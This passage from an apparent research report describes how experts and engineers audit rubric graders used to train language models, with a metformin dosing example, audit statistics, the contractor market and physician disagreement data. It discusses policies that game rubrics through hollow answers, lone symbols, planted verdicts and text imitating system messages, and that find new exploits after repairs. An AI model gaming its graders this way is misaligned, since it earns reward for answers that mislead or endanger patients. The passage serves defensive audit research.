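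The nine sets cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and none is specifically medical or legal. The design also limits the attacker to errors that the models can recognise, because the attacker has to name the defect and another model has to confirm it. If both models classify a withdrawn treatment as still standard, the attacker won't offer it as a defect, and the confirming model would reject it if it did. A policy in training can be rewarded for recommending that treatment without having to identify the error.

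### Changing how training uses the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* makes criteria harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. A policy then can't rely on the same easy point at every step. The method scores all answers to a question on the same subset, since comparing scores based on different criteria would be meaningless.

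The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over the last part of training, with each run's best score in brackets.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench's hardest questions | ResearchQA, a set of science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 (31.2) | 50.4 (67.5) |
| About 30% | 29.2 (30.9) | 56.8 (69.4) |
| About 50% | 30.1 (31.5) | 57.4 (69.8) |

The largest gains at any model size were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best scores with and without dropout barely differ, so dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get much of the same benefit, but would need the stronger judge to find the peak, and that judge costs 20 times as much per token. With half of the criteria removed, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37.2% of the medical criteria by the stronger judge's standard, compared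 with 40.4% without dropout.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and the system removes each copy with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. Neither version can penalise an error that no criterion mentions, because both only remove criteria from the rubric.

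The *protocol-level rubrics* in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* award points by group of criteria. A model sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, ordering tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as one description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The policy earns a group's points only if its answer meets every requirement in the group and the failure clause doesn't apply.

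Grouping changes which criteria are worth learning. Suppose a group earns points only if all three of its criteria are met, and the policy meets each of the first two 30% of the time, independently. Learning to meet the third then earns 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the group's points on average. If the policy meets each of the first two 90% of the time, learning the third earns 81%. Grouping therefore removes most of the reward for meeting an easy criterion alone, but a policy that is bad at a whole stage also gets little reward for learning its first part.

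The editing test described earlier also covered the grouped criteria and the protocol-level rubrics. Under all three scoring rules, a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Separate criteria | Same criteria, grouped | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
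| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The failure clauses did the most to prevent the needless test. After training with these rubrics, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which it had never trained on, compared with 26.0 after training on separate criteria. It also covered more of the ordinary checklist, 35.0 against 32.1. In reply to the message about a baby's fever, it wrote about half as much as the policy trained on separate criteria and met both of the physicians' requirements. However, the untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so the new rubrics recovered well under half of what training on separate criteria had lost.

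### Where the machines get their facts

The rule for keeping a new criterion in Dai and colleagues' system tests whether the criterion separates two answers, not whether it is true. If the referee's preferred answer had invented the figure of 30% for compressed structures in the chest, the criterion demanding that figure would still have passed, because only that answer stated it. The paper mentions that a model also checked the accepted criteria, but that model would need a correct source to catch the error.

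Such sources exist for medicine, where the proposer drew on StatPearls, a reference work by clinicians, and DailyMed, the US collection of drug labels. When the 9-billion-parameter model filled every role in the loop, repairing the rubrics gained 10.3 points with retrieval and 4.0 without it. Part of that difference arose because the policy also lost its search tools in the run without retrieval. The difference still suggests that a model attacking its own rubrics does better with facts that specialists have written down.

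The best argument against requiring experts in every audit is that a system can look some answers up. If a textbook states the correct dose, no physician has to read the rubric. But choosing the right source and applying it is difficult. When Farrow and colleagues checked claims with web searches, they flagged most of the planted errors but also flagged more than half of the original answers. Proof graders did much better with a marking scheme, but someone had to base that scheme on a correct solution.

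The evidence that these repairs work also comes from experts. Physicians wrote the HealthBench Professional criteria used to measure Dai and colleagues' gains, as well as the criteria that showed the fall in quality in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

The faults that remain after automated repair also increasingly require outside knowledge. In the runs aimed at ProfBench, wrong or arbitrary criteria rose from 28% of cases in the first half of training to 35% in the second. In those aimed at PRBench, cases where the referee had preferred the wrong answer rose from 19% to 30%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to training removing the easier flaws and leaving the ones the loop can't verify. These two categories made up 31% of cases across all three benchmarks and 56% for ProfBench. A tax specialist could settle many of them by looking up which rate applied on the date of the transaction.

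## How does a subject expert test a grader, and what does the engineer do?

No AI laboratory seems to have published an account of how experts check the graders it uses in training, but researchers have published most of the separate steps. Together, these steps make an audit that one expert and one engineer can run on one rubric.

The overdose example can show how a subject expert tests a grader. Its rubric gave +10 for recommending the first-line drug, +6 for mentioning kidney function, +4 for advising follow-up and −5 for telling the patient to stop an existing medicine abruptly. Suppose the patient has type 2 diabetes and heart failure, and the first-line drug is metformin, which patients usually start at 500 milligrams once or twice a day.

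### Before the expert reads the rubric

The expert, here a physician, reads only the patient's question and writes down what a competent answer needs. The list might include a suitable drug, a starting dose, how fast to raise it, the maximum dose, the kidney function below which metformin is unsafe, what to do during an illness with vomiting, and when to repeat the blood test. Then the physician opens the rubric and looks for a criterion to match each item. This rubric has none for the starting dose, the maximum dose or the illness.

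An expert who reads the rubric first may check whether each item is right and never ask what is missing. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) describes a process in which models draft the criteria for a set of medical consultations and clinicians then review and filter them. That should remove bad criteria, but it gives the clinicians less reason to think of missing ones.

A similar step appears in RIFT, a list of the ways rubrics fail. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds the list from 255 annotations of 85 rubrics, starting with free-form criticism that three experts wrote before any categories existed. Its rule for finding missing criteria is to list the request's core requirements and check whether any criterion covers each one. RIFT counts only requirements that the request implies, so a physician can add the ones that the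 patient didn't know to ask about.

A model could also do this reading, but so far models do it unreliably. Aich and colleagues planted defects in human-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as free of defects. It missed the defect in all 60 cases where a criterion demanded a correct fact without supplying it, as "gives the correct dose" does.

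In *Are We Grading Properly?*, five models looked for the defects RIFT lists in HealthBench Professional. For 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the models found a criterion missing. But when they had to identify which criteria were defective, they agreed only a little more often than chance, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the defect. They were much more consistent when applying the rubric, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 on whether an answer met a criterion. Experts might disagree about defects too, but the paper has no human labels to compare.

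### Writing the test answers

The physician next writes three answers to the patient's question.

The near-miss answer gives the dose as 5,000 milligrams instead of 500 and is otherwise good. The type of error affects how hard the test is. According to Farrow and colleagues, RubricRobustness, a 2026 test by Manasi Sharma, found that negating a sentence changes HealthBench scores a lot, but adding irrelevant text changes them far less. An answer that says "do not take metformin" would therefore be an easy test, while a wrong number in an otherwise unchanged sentence is harder.

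The hollow answer is meant to meet each criterion with as little content as possible: "Metformin is the usual first choice. Kidney function is an important consideration, and you should arrange appropriate follow-up." The physician has to write it with the rubric open. RIFT counts a rubric as hackable if a poor answer could easily get full marks, and the physician can check this by writing one.

The correct but unorthodox answer is one that a specialist would accept but the rubric's writer did not expect. For this patient, the physician might recommend empagliflozin, a newer diabetes drug that also reduces hospital admissions for heart failure, at its usual dose of 10 milligrams a day. This answer tests for the opposite error, in which the rubric gives good work a low score.

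A harmless edit of a good answer makes a useful control, since its score shouldn't change. The idea goes back at least to FBI, an early test of model judges described in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni et al., 2024). Doddapaneni and colleagues planted flaws in good answers to test the judges on factual accuracy, instruction following, coherence and reasoning, and made other edits that didn't affect quality. Farrow and colleagues report that the judges missed the planted drop in quality more than half the time. Those judges are now old, but the design is still in use.

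A model can draft many of these answers. Gunjal and colleagues publish a prompt that asks a model to make an ideal medical answer strictly worse but still plausible, for instance by adding a subtle inaccuracy or replacing specific advice with generalities. The model must also list the text it added and removed, so a physician can quickly check whether the change does any harm.

### Running the judge and reporting the scores

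The engineer runs the judge on every answer more than once, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Each run uses the same settings as in training, and the engineer records each verdict separately. When Chen and colleagues compared good answers with near-misses, they ran three trials with the two answers in both orders and took the majority decision.

For a training reward, the engineer should report both the majority verdict and how often the judge gives credit. Suppose a rubric has a 10-point criterion for the dose, and a hollow answer says only "start at the recommended dose". If the judge credits that phrase in 3 runs out of 10, a majority vote records no error. But training normally uses one verdict per answer, so a policy that keeps writing the phrase earns 3 of the 10 points on average.

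*RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates health assistants, degrades the information behind an item and reports two figures. The detection rate is the share of items whose score falls, and the mean penalty is the average relative size of the fall. Both are useful for near-miss answers, because a grader can lower the score for every error and still take off too little. A negative penalty means the grader gave the degraded version a higher score.

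The physician also marks the same criteria by hand so that the engineer can compare the grader's verdicts with the physician's. RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark, tests judges this way against fixed rubrics. Farrow and colleagues report that even leading models did poorly on it, especially where there is no well-defined correct answer. RubricEval doesn't test the rubrics themselves, so it can't reveal a rubric gap.

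### Rewriting the criteria

In this example, the overdose and the hollow answer both get full marks in the first round. The physician adds a criterion worth +10: "Gives a starting dose of metformin between 500 and 1,000 milligrams a day." If the judge makes no mistakes, the scores change as follows.

| Answer | Original rubric | With the dose criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Full, correct dose | 25/25 = 1.00 | 35/35 = 1.00 |
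| Near-miss: full, tenfold overdose | 25/25 = 1.00 | 25/35 = 0.71 |
| Hollow | 25/25 = 1.00 | 25/35 = 0.71 |
| Terse and correct, omits kidney function | 19/25 = 0.76 | 29/35 = 0.83 |
| Unorthodox: empagliflozin, well explained | 15/25 = 0.60 | 15/35 = 0.43 |

The terse correct answer now scores higher than the dangerous one, but the table shows two remaining problems. The hollow answer and the overdose have equal scores, so training would not teach the policy that omitting the dose is safer than giving a dangerous one. The unorthodox answer has fallen even further behind, because the new criterion assumes metformin.

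For the second problem, the physician can rewrite both drug criteria to accept either medicine at its own usual dose. For the first, a penalty of −10 for recommending more than 2,550 milligrams of metformin a day, the US label's maximum, would lower the overdose answer's score to 25/45, or 0.56, and raise the hollow answer's to 35/45, or 0.78. But it would also raise a blank answer's score from 5/35, or 0.14, to 15/45, or 0.33, because this scoring rule gives points for every fault avoided.

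Setting the size of each weight is also a medical decision. Aich and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails only one essential requirement. With the dose criterion at +10, an answer that gets only the dose wrong keeps 71%. In the 60 human-written rubrics they examined, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential requirement kept 95% on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could compare, the weights conflicted with a ranking of what was essential made by five expert characters played by GPT-5.5. Because the ranking came from a model, the people who wrote the rubrics may have been right.

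### Retesting with fresh answers

The repaired rubric will handle the old test answers well, since the physician wrote the new criteria with them in view. The second round therefore needs new ones:

- One near-miss answer gives the right starting dose but says that people with severe kidney disease can safely take metformin.
- Another starts at 500 milligrams and adds 500 every week until the patient's blood sugar is normal, with no upper limit.

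Both answers score 35/35 with the dose criterion. The first meets "mentions kidney function", and the second states a correct starting dose. Adding the penalty for doses above 2,550 milligrams doesn't help, because neither answer names such a dose. The physician has to replace the kidney criterion with one that states the safe limit, and add one for the maximum dose.

Training runs also show why one repair isn't enough. In four of the runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the experimenters used a fixed rule to block one kind of empty answer. In three of the four, the policy then exploited another kind, which the experimenters had predicted before training. Automated adversaries also usually found a new way to beat a rubric that had been repaired once.

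The audit can stop when new answers no longer reveal faults worth fixing. A rubric can't cover everything, and each added criterion gives the judge more chances to make mistakes.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the physician and the engineer prepare 30 different hollow answers, and the judge correctly refuses credit for all of them. The true rate of false credit may still be above zero. If the judge wrongly credits a share $p$ of such answers, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

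$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

If an expert submits 30 wrong answers and the grader credits none of them, the expert can be 95% confident that the false-credit rate is below about 10%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. It is 26% after 10 attempts with no false credit, 3% after 100, and 1% after 300. A judge that gives false credit 1% of the time would pass a 30-answer test about 74% of the time.

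Running the judge 30 times on the same answer measures how steady the judge is on that answer but gives the auditors little information about other hollow answers, so it doesn't count as 30 attempts. Testing 30 answers that differ by only a few words is not much better.

The bound also applies only to answers like those in the test. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of model-written rubrics, likewise describes its result as conditional on the attacker and on the referee that checked the attacks. Training changes the mix of answers, so a bound from 30 handwritten answers may not hold at step 200 of training.

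### Checks that need an engineer

A physician can't tell from the rubric whether the software applies it correctly, so the engineer checks, starting with the judge's prompt. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model, prints an example of the prompt for positive criteria, which asks the judge to return true or false under the label "acceptable". For a positive criterion, "acceptable" means the same as "met". For a negative criterion, it could easily mean the opposite, since an answer that commits the fault is not acceptable. If the judge used the label that way and the scoring code still treated "acceptable" as "met", the code would penalize every answer that avoided the fault.

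The engineer then checks the scoring rule by hand on a few answers. Mahmoud and colleagues scored HealthBench answers with the benchmark's original rule and with their own, which also gives credit for avoiding faults. Their rule gave uniformly higher scores, but both rules showed the same trend over training. With the new dose criterion, HealthBench's rule gives the overdose 20/30, or 0.67, the terse correct answer 24/30, or 0.80, and a blank answer 0. The rule from Mahmoud and colleagues ranks these three answers in the same order, but it gives a policy credit for a blank answer.

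Scale tests need no medical knowledge either:

- **Reverse the criterion.** In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the answers stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers by one model and 32.2% of those by another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor advises against it. Even so, figures this low suggest that the judge often ignores what the criterion says.
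- **Reorder and reword the rubric.** *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares the original rubric with one in reverse order and one in different words. Scoring methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more than methods that adjusted the scores afterwards.
- **Change the judge.** *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports nearly the same gain in accuracy on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the judge (4.2 points) and with o3 (3.8 points). This makes a quirk of one judge less likely but doesn't rule out a missing criterion.

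The engineer also tries the format tricks: lone symbols, planted verdicts, self-praise, padding and text that imitates a system message.

Some test results have to go back to the expert. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, splitting criteria that ask for "at least one of the following" into separate items lowered scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 points. In 52 of 219 such criteria, the answer had met exactly one listed item and received full credit. An engineer can find those 52 cases, but a clinician has to decide whether one item was enough.

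### Reading answers during training

An audit before training uses answers that people or other models wrote. Once training starts, the expert should read the policy's own highest-scoring answers, because false credit and rubric gaps raise scores. The expert should also read a few low-scoring answers, which may include good ones that the rubric rejects.

This is feasible. If the physician reads 20 answers every 25 steps in a 300-step run, at five minutes each, the reading takes 20 hours. That covers only 240 of perhaps 150,000 answers, so which answers the physician reads matters more than how many.

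Dai and colleagues have a model do a similar job. It reads samples of recently graded answers and decides for each whether the policy failed a fair task, the task or rubric was at fault, or the policy succeeded. A physician could use the same three verdicts and send the rubric back for repair after the second. After any change to the rubric, the engineer has to regrade stored answers with the new version, because otherwise a jump in the reward could come from the new criteria alone.

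Expert reading and automatic counting work well together. Once the physician has set the safe range for metformin, the engineer can write a short program that extracts every metformin dose from the policy's answers and counts those outside the range. The physician then needs to read only the answers with out-of-range doses, and a rise in their number would be an early warning.

### Where the expert's method fails

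When experts write bad answers to test a grader, they write the mistakes that people make, but a policy in training is not limited to those. A physician asked for a bad answer about diabetes will think of a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, but probably not of the lone symbols that some model judges accept as answers in mathematics.

An expert can also spend hours on a flaw that the policy would never find. Exposure, the predictor in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, depends partly on how often the policy produces a pattern. The engineer can measure that by sampling the policy before training. The experimenters sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one run produces, which was enough to detect every kind of empty answer that could take over first.

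By the same approximation used for clean results, a pattern that never appears in 4,000 independent answers probably has a rate below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. With 256 answers per step, that is at most about one such answer every five steps. In the paper's main runs, no pattern took over unless the expected number of answers the judge rewarded for it was at least 1.92 per step at the start. Those runs lasted only 300 steps, so rarer flaws might emerge in a longer run.

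The paper's detectors could recognise an empty answer by fixed rules, but no such rule can pick out an unfamiliar medical error from 4,000 fluent answers. The physician therefore has to read some of the sample before anyone can count the error. This means the best starting point for a near-miss answer may be an answer the policy has already written.

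## How are expert reviewers recruited, vetted and paid?

The audit of the metformin rubric needed a physician who knew the doses, was willing to write bad answers on purpose, and stayed for a second round. Research teams have described in some detail how they found experts for their benchmarks. The companies that supply experts to AI laboratories publish less, so most public knowledge about them comes from journalists and the companies' own claims.

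### How benchmark teams chose their experts

OpenAI reports that the 262 physicians behind HealthBench had practised in 60 countries and 26 specialties. PRBench's legal and financial contributors qualified mainly through degrees and work experience. The vetting was more elaborate for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required at least four years in the occupation and a résumé showing promotion, recognition and management responsibility. Candidates then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants went on to write tasks. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, and each occupation had at least five of them.

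Once the work began, the researchers first read all the tasks themselves and trained the experts who consistently wrote good ones to be reviewers. Each task then went through at least three reviews. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules, someone from the occupation checked that it was realistic, and a third expert worked with the task's author until it met the standard.

Dekoninck and colleagues needed a smaller panel for the Open Proof Corpus and approached each of the 13 judges personally. Three of the most active had already evaluated proofs written by models. In a pilot, four experienced judges marked about 300 proofs, and two judges marked about 35% of these so the team could find ambiguities in its instructions. One judge acted as coordinator, examined disagreements throughout the project, and talked to any judge who had many of them. The panel finished in four weeks,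 at roughly 400 proofs per judge.

These methods select for abilities that only partly match what an auditor needs. GDPval promoted people for writing good tasks, and success in an olympiad shows skill at solving problems. Someone can excel at writing tasks or solving problems and still not notice that a rubric omits a drug's maximum dose.

### The market in 2026

AI laboratories also buy expert work from data companies, which recruit professionals as independent contractors. Three of the largest are Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which count their people differently. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says its network has more than 100,000 experts, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026). Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to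 *You Could Be Next* (2026), by The Verge and New York Magazine.

Far fewer people work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the company's stated average rate, so most probably work part-time. *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, describes a hospital doctor who works nights for 50 to 60 hours a week and adds about ten hours for Mercor on her days off.

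The table gives hourly pay reported in September and October 2026. The two October figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The rest come from Mercor's advertisements and website, as reported by Dagens PS.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys (October) | Up to $400 |
| Condensed-matter physicists (October) | $170 |
| Doctors | $110–250 |
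| Finance experts | $60–180 |
| Lawyers in general | $60–150 |
| Average for Mercor's experts | $111 |
| Average for AI trainers in the whole industry | $31 |

Contractors may later earn less than the advertised rate. One Mercor contractor told The Verge that her third project was nearly identical to her first but harder, and paid $8 an hour less.

Foody says that the laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He sells that work, so he has a reason to describe it as scarce, and many contractors say they can't get enough projects. The same woman applied for dozens and got three. A linguist who had written rubrics for a year went five months without work, and found requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. Both accounts could be true if the shortage is limited to certain professions. An audit that needs a tax lawyer may then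 be hard to staff while thousands of other graduates wait for tasks.

At these rates, the cost of expert time wouldn't stop most audits. The 20 hours of reading suggested earlier for one training run would cost $2,200 to $5,000 at the advertised rates for doctors, plus the data company's fee. Checking every rubric would cost far more. Spending an hour on each of the 12,519 medical questions in the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues would cost $1.4 million to $3.1 million. Comparing long documents also takes time. GDPval's graders needed more than an hour for each comparison, and testing one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours.

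### Does the credential fit the task?

Vetting often checks a reviewer's profession but not their specialty. A dermatologist and a diabetes specialist are both physicians, but the dermatologist may not remember the kidney-function limit for metformin. GDPval required experience in the specific occupation and sector, and its experts came from different sub-specialties, but five people can't cover every branch of law. A patent lawyer can confirm that a contract task looks realistic and still miss an exception in landlord law.

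Developers sometimes ask for experts in a narrower specialty. The Verge reports that an AI lab may first order work from chemists and later decide it wants only organic chemists, and the others then leave the project.

An interview can test experience that a degree doesn't guarantee. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Its interviewer is an AI system. When a school social worker described a family she had helped, it asked her for more detail about the parent, much as her human supervisors would, according to El Cronista. But candidates talk about cases they know well, and an audit may concern a case they have never seen.

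The Open Proof Corpus gave undergraduate mathematics only to judges qualified to mark it, and those judges could decline a proof outside their expertise. A contractor with a time target and no promise of further work has less reason to decline work outside their expertise.

### Experts who consult a chatbot

Data companies sell verified human expertise, so they forbid their contractors to use AI for the work, but some do anyway. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged the company had caught people using AI to critique AI. It is not known how common this is.

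Time pressure seems to be one reason experts use chatbots for this work. The Verge describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it, then had another chatbot make it sound more human. Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their working time, partly to prevent this, but she had switched it off.

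A reviewer who pastes answers into a model wastes the fee and also weakens the audit. Suppose a competent expert catches 80% of the errors that the judge misses, while a reviewer who relies on a model much like the judge catches none. If three reviewers in ten do this and each reviewer reads different answers, the panel catches 56% of those errors, but the developer would still think that people had checked everything. The reviewers' verdicts would also agree with the judge's unusually often, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

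Dekoninck and colleagues openly allowed their judges some AI help. After several hundred proofs, the judges began to receive summaries in which OpenAI's o4-mini listed possible gaps without giving a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the summaries swayed the judges, the team compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. They still withheld the summaries in experiments where a model selected the best proof, because AI would have influenced both the selection and the judging.

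A data company could run a similar comparison on each contractor. A sudden rise in someone's agreement with one model would be a reason to look at that person's work, though it wouldn't prove anything.

### Who reviews the rubric's authors?

Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics they wrote after consulting colleagues in their field. Consulting colleagues probably improves the rubric, but it also leaves fewer people who could audit it independently. A physician who forgot the maximum dose when writing the rubric is likely to forget it again when grading, and a colleague who approved the rubric has already accepted the omission.

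Patwardhan and colleagues drew most of their reviewers from the people who had written the tasks, so the reviewers shared a training course and a view of what a good task looks like. For the final grading they brought in additional experts, who compared unlabelled pieces of work. These experts could still sometimes tell who had done the work, because one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

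Some commercial projects divide the work between teams. The social worker belongs to a team of 40 that writes requests based on fictional cases, and another team reviews the model's answers. The Verge also describes people whose only job is grading other people's rubrics. This division stops contractors from marking their own work, but a second team that receives the rubric along with the answers may not look for missing criteria.

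Reviewers also need to be free to report problems. Contractors told The Verge that managers threatened to drop people who worked too slowly, and that colleagues who exceeded a target time were gone from the project the next day. An auditor who rejects a rubric delays those managers and gives them more work. An auditor whose next contract comes from someone else would risk less by doing so, though these accounts don't show that contractors held back criticism for fear of being dropped.

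### Working for an unnamed client

Contractors usually don't know which company will use their work. Projects have code names, managers call the customer "the client", and contracts forbid anyone who learns the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. The workers The Verge interviewed often didn't know what a project was for either.

A developer can withhold its name from an auditor, but the auditor needs to know the judge's instructions, the scoring rule and that the score will train a policy. For example, a lawyer might approve a criterion that asks for exceptions "such as" three named ones, assuming that an answer needs all three. If the judge's instructions are to accept one, the criterion gives full points for a third of the content the lawyer expected.

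Secrecy also makes it harder for contractors to learn from one another. Someone who has seen a judge accept answers that lack substance on one project can't easily tell people on the next project about it.

Short contracts add to the problem. One contractor's first project stopped two days after she joined, and the company cancelled it within the week. The Verge traces these interruptions partly to laboratories, which order a batch of data, pause the project while they find out how the data affect the model, and then change the order or end it. The pause comes at a bad time for an audit, because the policy's answers after training are the best evidence of what the rubric rewards, and the people who wrote the rubric may have left by then.

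Mint reports that people might stay on one project for weeks or even months, and the linguist's rubric work lasted a year. He became practised at writing questions that models got wrong, but as the models improved, his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. This kind of practice may also help someone fool a grader, but the contractors' accounts don't show whether it does.

### What makes someone good at finding grader faults?

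Nobody appears to have tested whether training, seniority or a matching specialty makes a reviewer better at auditing these rewards. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. In the Open Proof Corpus, most disagreements came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not prevent. GDPval's graders agreed about 71% of the time, but they were judging which piece of work was better, not whether a rubric had a gap. HealthBench's data allow only a weak test of specialty match, because they record physicians' verdicts on criteria and not their success at finding planted faults. A medical student explained the danger of the aspirin error to Farrow and colleagues, but this single case shows at most that junior reviewers can be useful.

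The missing experiment would not be expensive. Researchers could give specialists in the topic and physicians from other fields a set of answers with one planted error each, mixed with unaltered answers to measure false alarms. By the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 80 faulty answers per group to distinguish a group that catches 80% of the errors from one that catches 60%. At five minutes each, the 160 readings would take about 13 hours and cost some $3,300 at the highest advertised rate for doctors. The unaltered answers would perhaps double that. The same design could compare reviewers with and without training, or new doctors with senior ones. Each group would need enough reviewers that a few unusually careful ones could not decide the result.

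## What should an audit do when the experts disagree?

Careful recruiting makes it more likely that every reviewer is competent, but competent reviewers still disagree. The clinicians who reviewed the planted medical errors gave the same verdict on only 69.2% of the pairs. Two physicians may disagree about whether a judge gave false credit, but the grader still has to score the answer one way or the other.

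### How often HealthBench's physicians disagreed

When OpenAI tested HealthBench's judge against physicians, it published the physicians' individual verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 of them. The verdicts came from 186 physicians and cover 29,511 cases, each of which is one answer checked against one of HealthBench's 34 shared criteria.

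The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Disagreement was lowest in conversations about hedging (19.2%) and highest in those about asking for missing context (30.0%).

Agreement on the other 77.5% sounds high, but the physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met, and two people who usually say "met" will often agree by luck. The expected share is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. Cohen's kappa is then

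$$\kappa\approx\frac{0.775-0.646}{1-0.646}\approx 0.36$$

This approximation from the published totals assumes that every case has two graders, which is true of 94.1% of them, and that all physicians say "met" equally often. On the same measure, the two experts who marked PRBench answers for Akyürek and colleagues reached 0.589. PRBench's criteria were written for single tasks, while HealthBench's shared criteria are broader, which may account for part of the gap. Kappa also depends on how often graders say "met". The same 77.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55 if physicians had marked half of the criteria as met, and 0.12 if they had marked 85%.

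The same totals show what a typical 1,000 cases would look like:

| Verdicts of the two physicians | Approximate number | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 658 | 593 |
| They disagree | 225 | 354 |
| Both say "not met" | 117 | 53 |

When one physician says "met", the other agrees about 85% of the time, but when one says "not met", the other agrees only about half the time. Auditors find false credit by finding a "not met" that the judge missed, so a single physician's objection is a reason to ask a second physician but not yet a finding.

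### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in the verdicts among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others across all cases |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| The particular case | 81.8% | Everything else, including how one physician reads one answer against one criterion |

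Removing strict or lenient physicians would barely help, since individual strictness matters so little. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but the test was weak because it relied on guessing each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

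The 81.8% share of variance includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in answer quality that both physicians recognised, because the model has no separate term for the answer. By the approximation used for kappa, about 20 of the 81.8 points are differences in quality and about 60 are physicians reading the same case differently. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so a few bad criteria do not account for the disagreement.

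### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on how uncertain the conversation was. Some conversations lacked facts that the user could have supplied, and others raised questions with no settled medical answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that no further information would remove | 2,376 | 13.4% |
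| Some uncertainty that more information would reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of disagreement are 0.280/0.720, or 0.39, in the last row and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, in the first. Their ratio, the *odds ratio*, is about 2.6, close to the 2.55 that Borgohain and Mariathas report. The odds ratio for real medical uncertainty is 1.01, so that uncertainty made no detectable difference.

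A plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unsettled, but when a message leaves out the patient's age or kidney function, each may imagine a different patient. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however. HealthBench also applies different shared criteria to different types of conversation, which may account for some of the gap.

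An auditor can still act on a disagreement with little effort. If two physicians disagree about an answer on metformin, the auditor can ask each of them what kidney function they assumed. If the assumptions differ, the auditor can state the patient's kidney function in the question or add a criterion that rewards answers for asking about it.

### Do physicians agree about clearly bad answers?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. They measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met". Disagreement was 1.9% where that share was above 94% and 38.5% in the lowest-quality group, where the share was below half.

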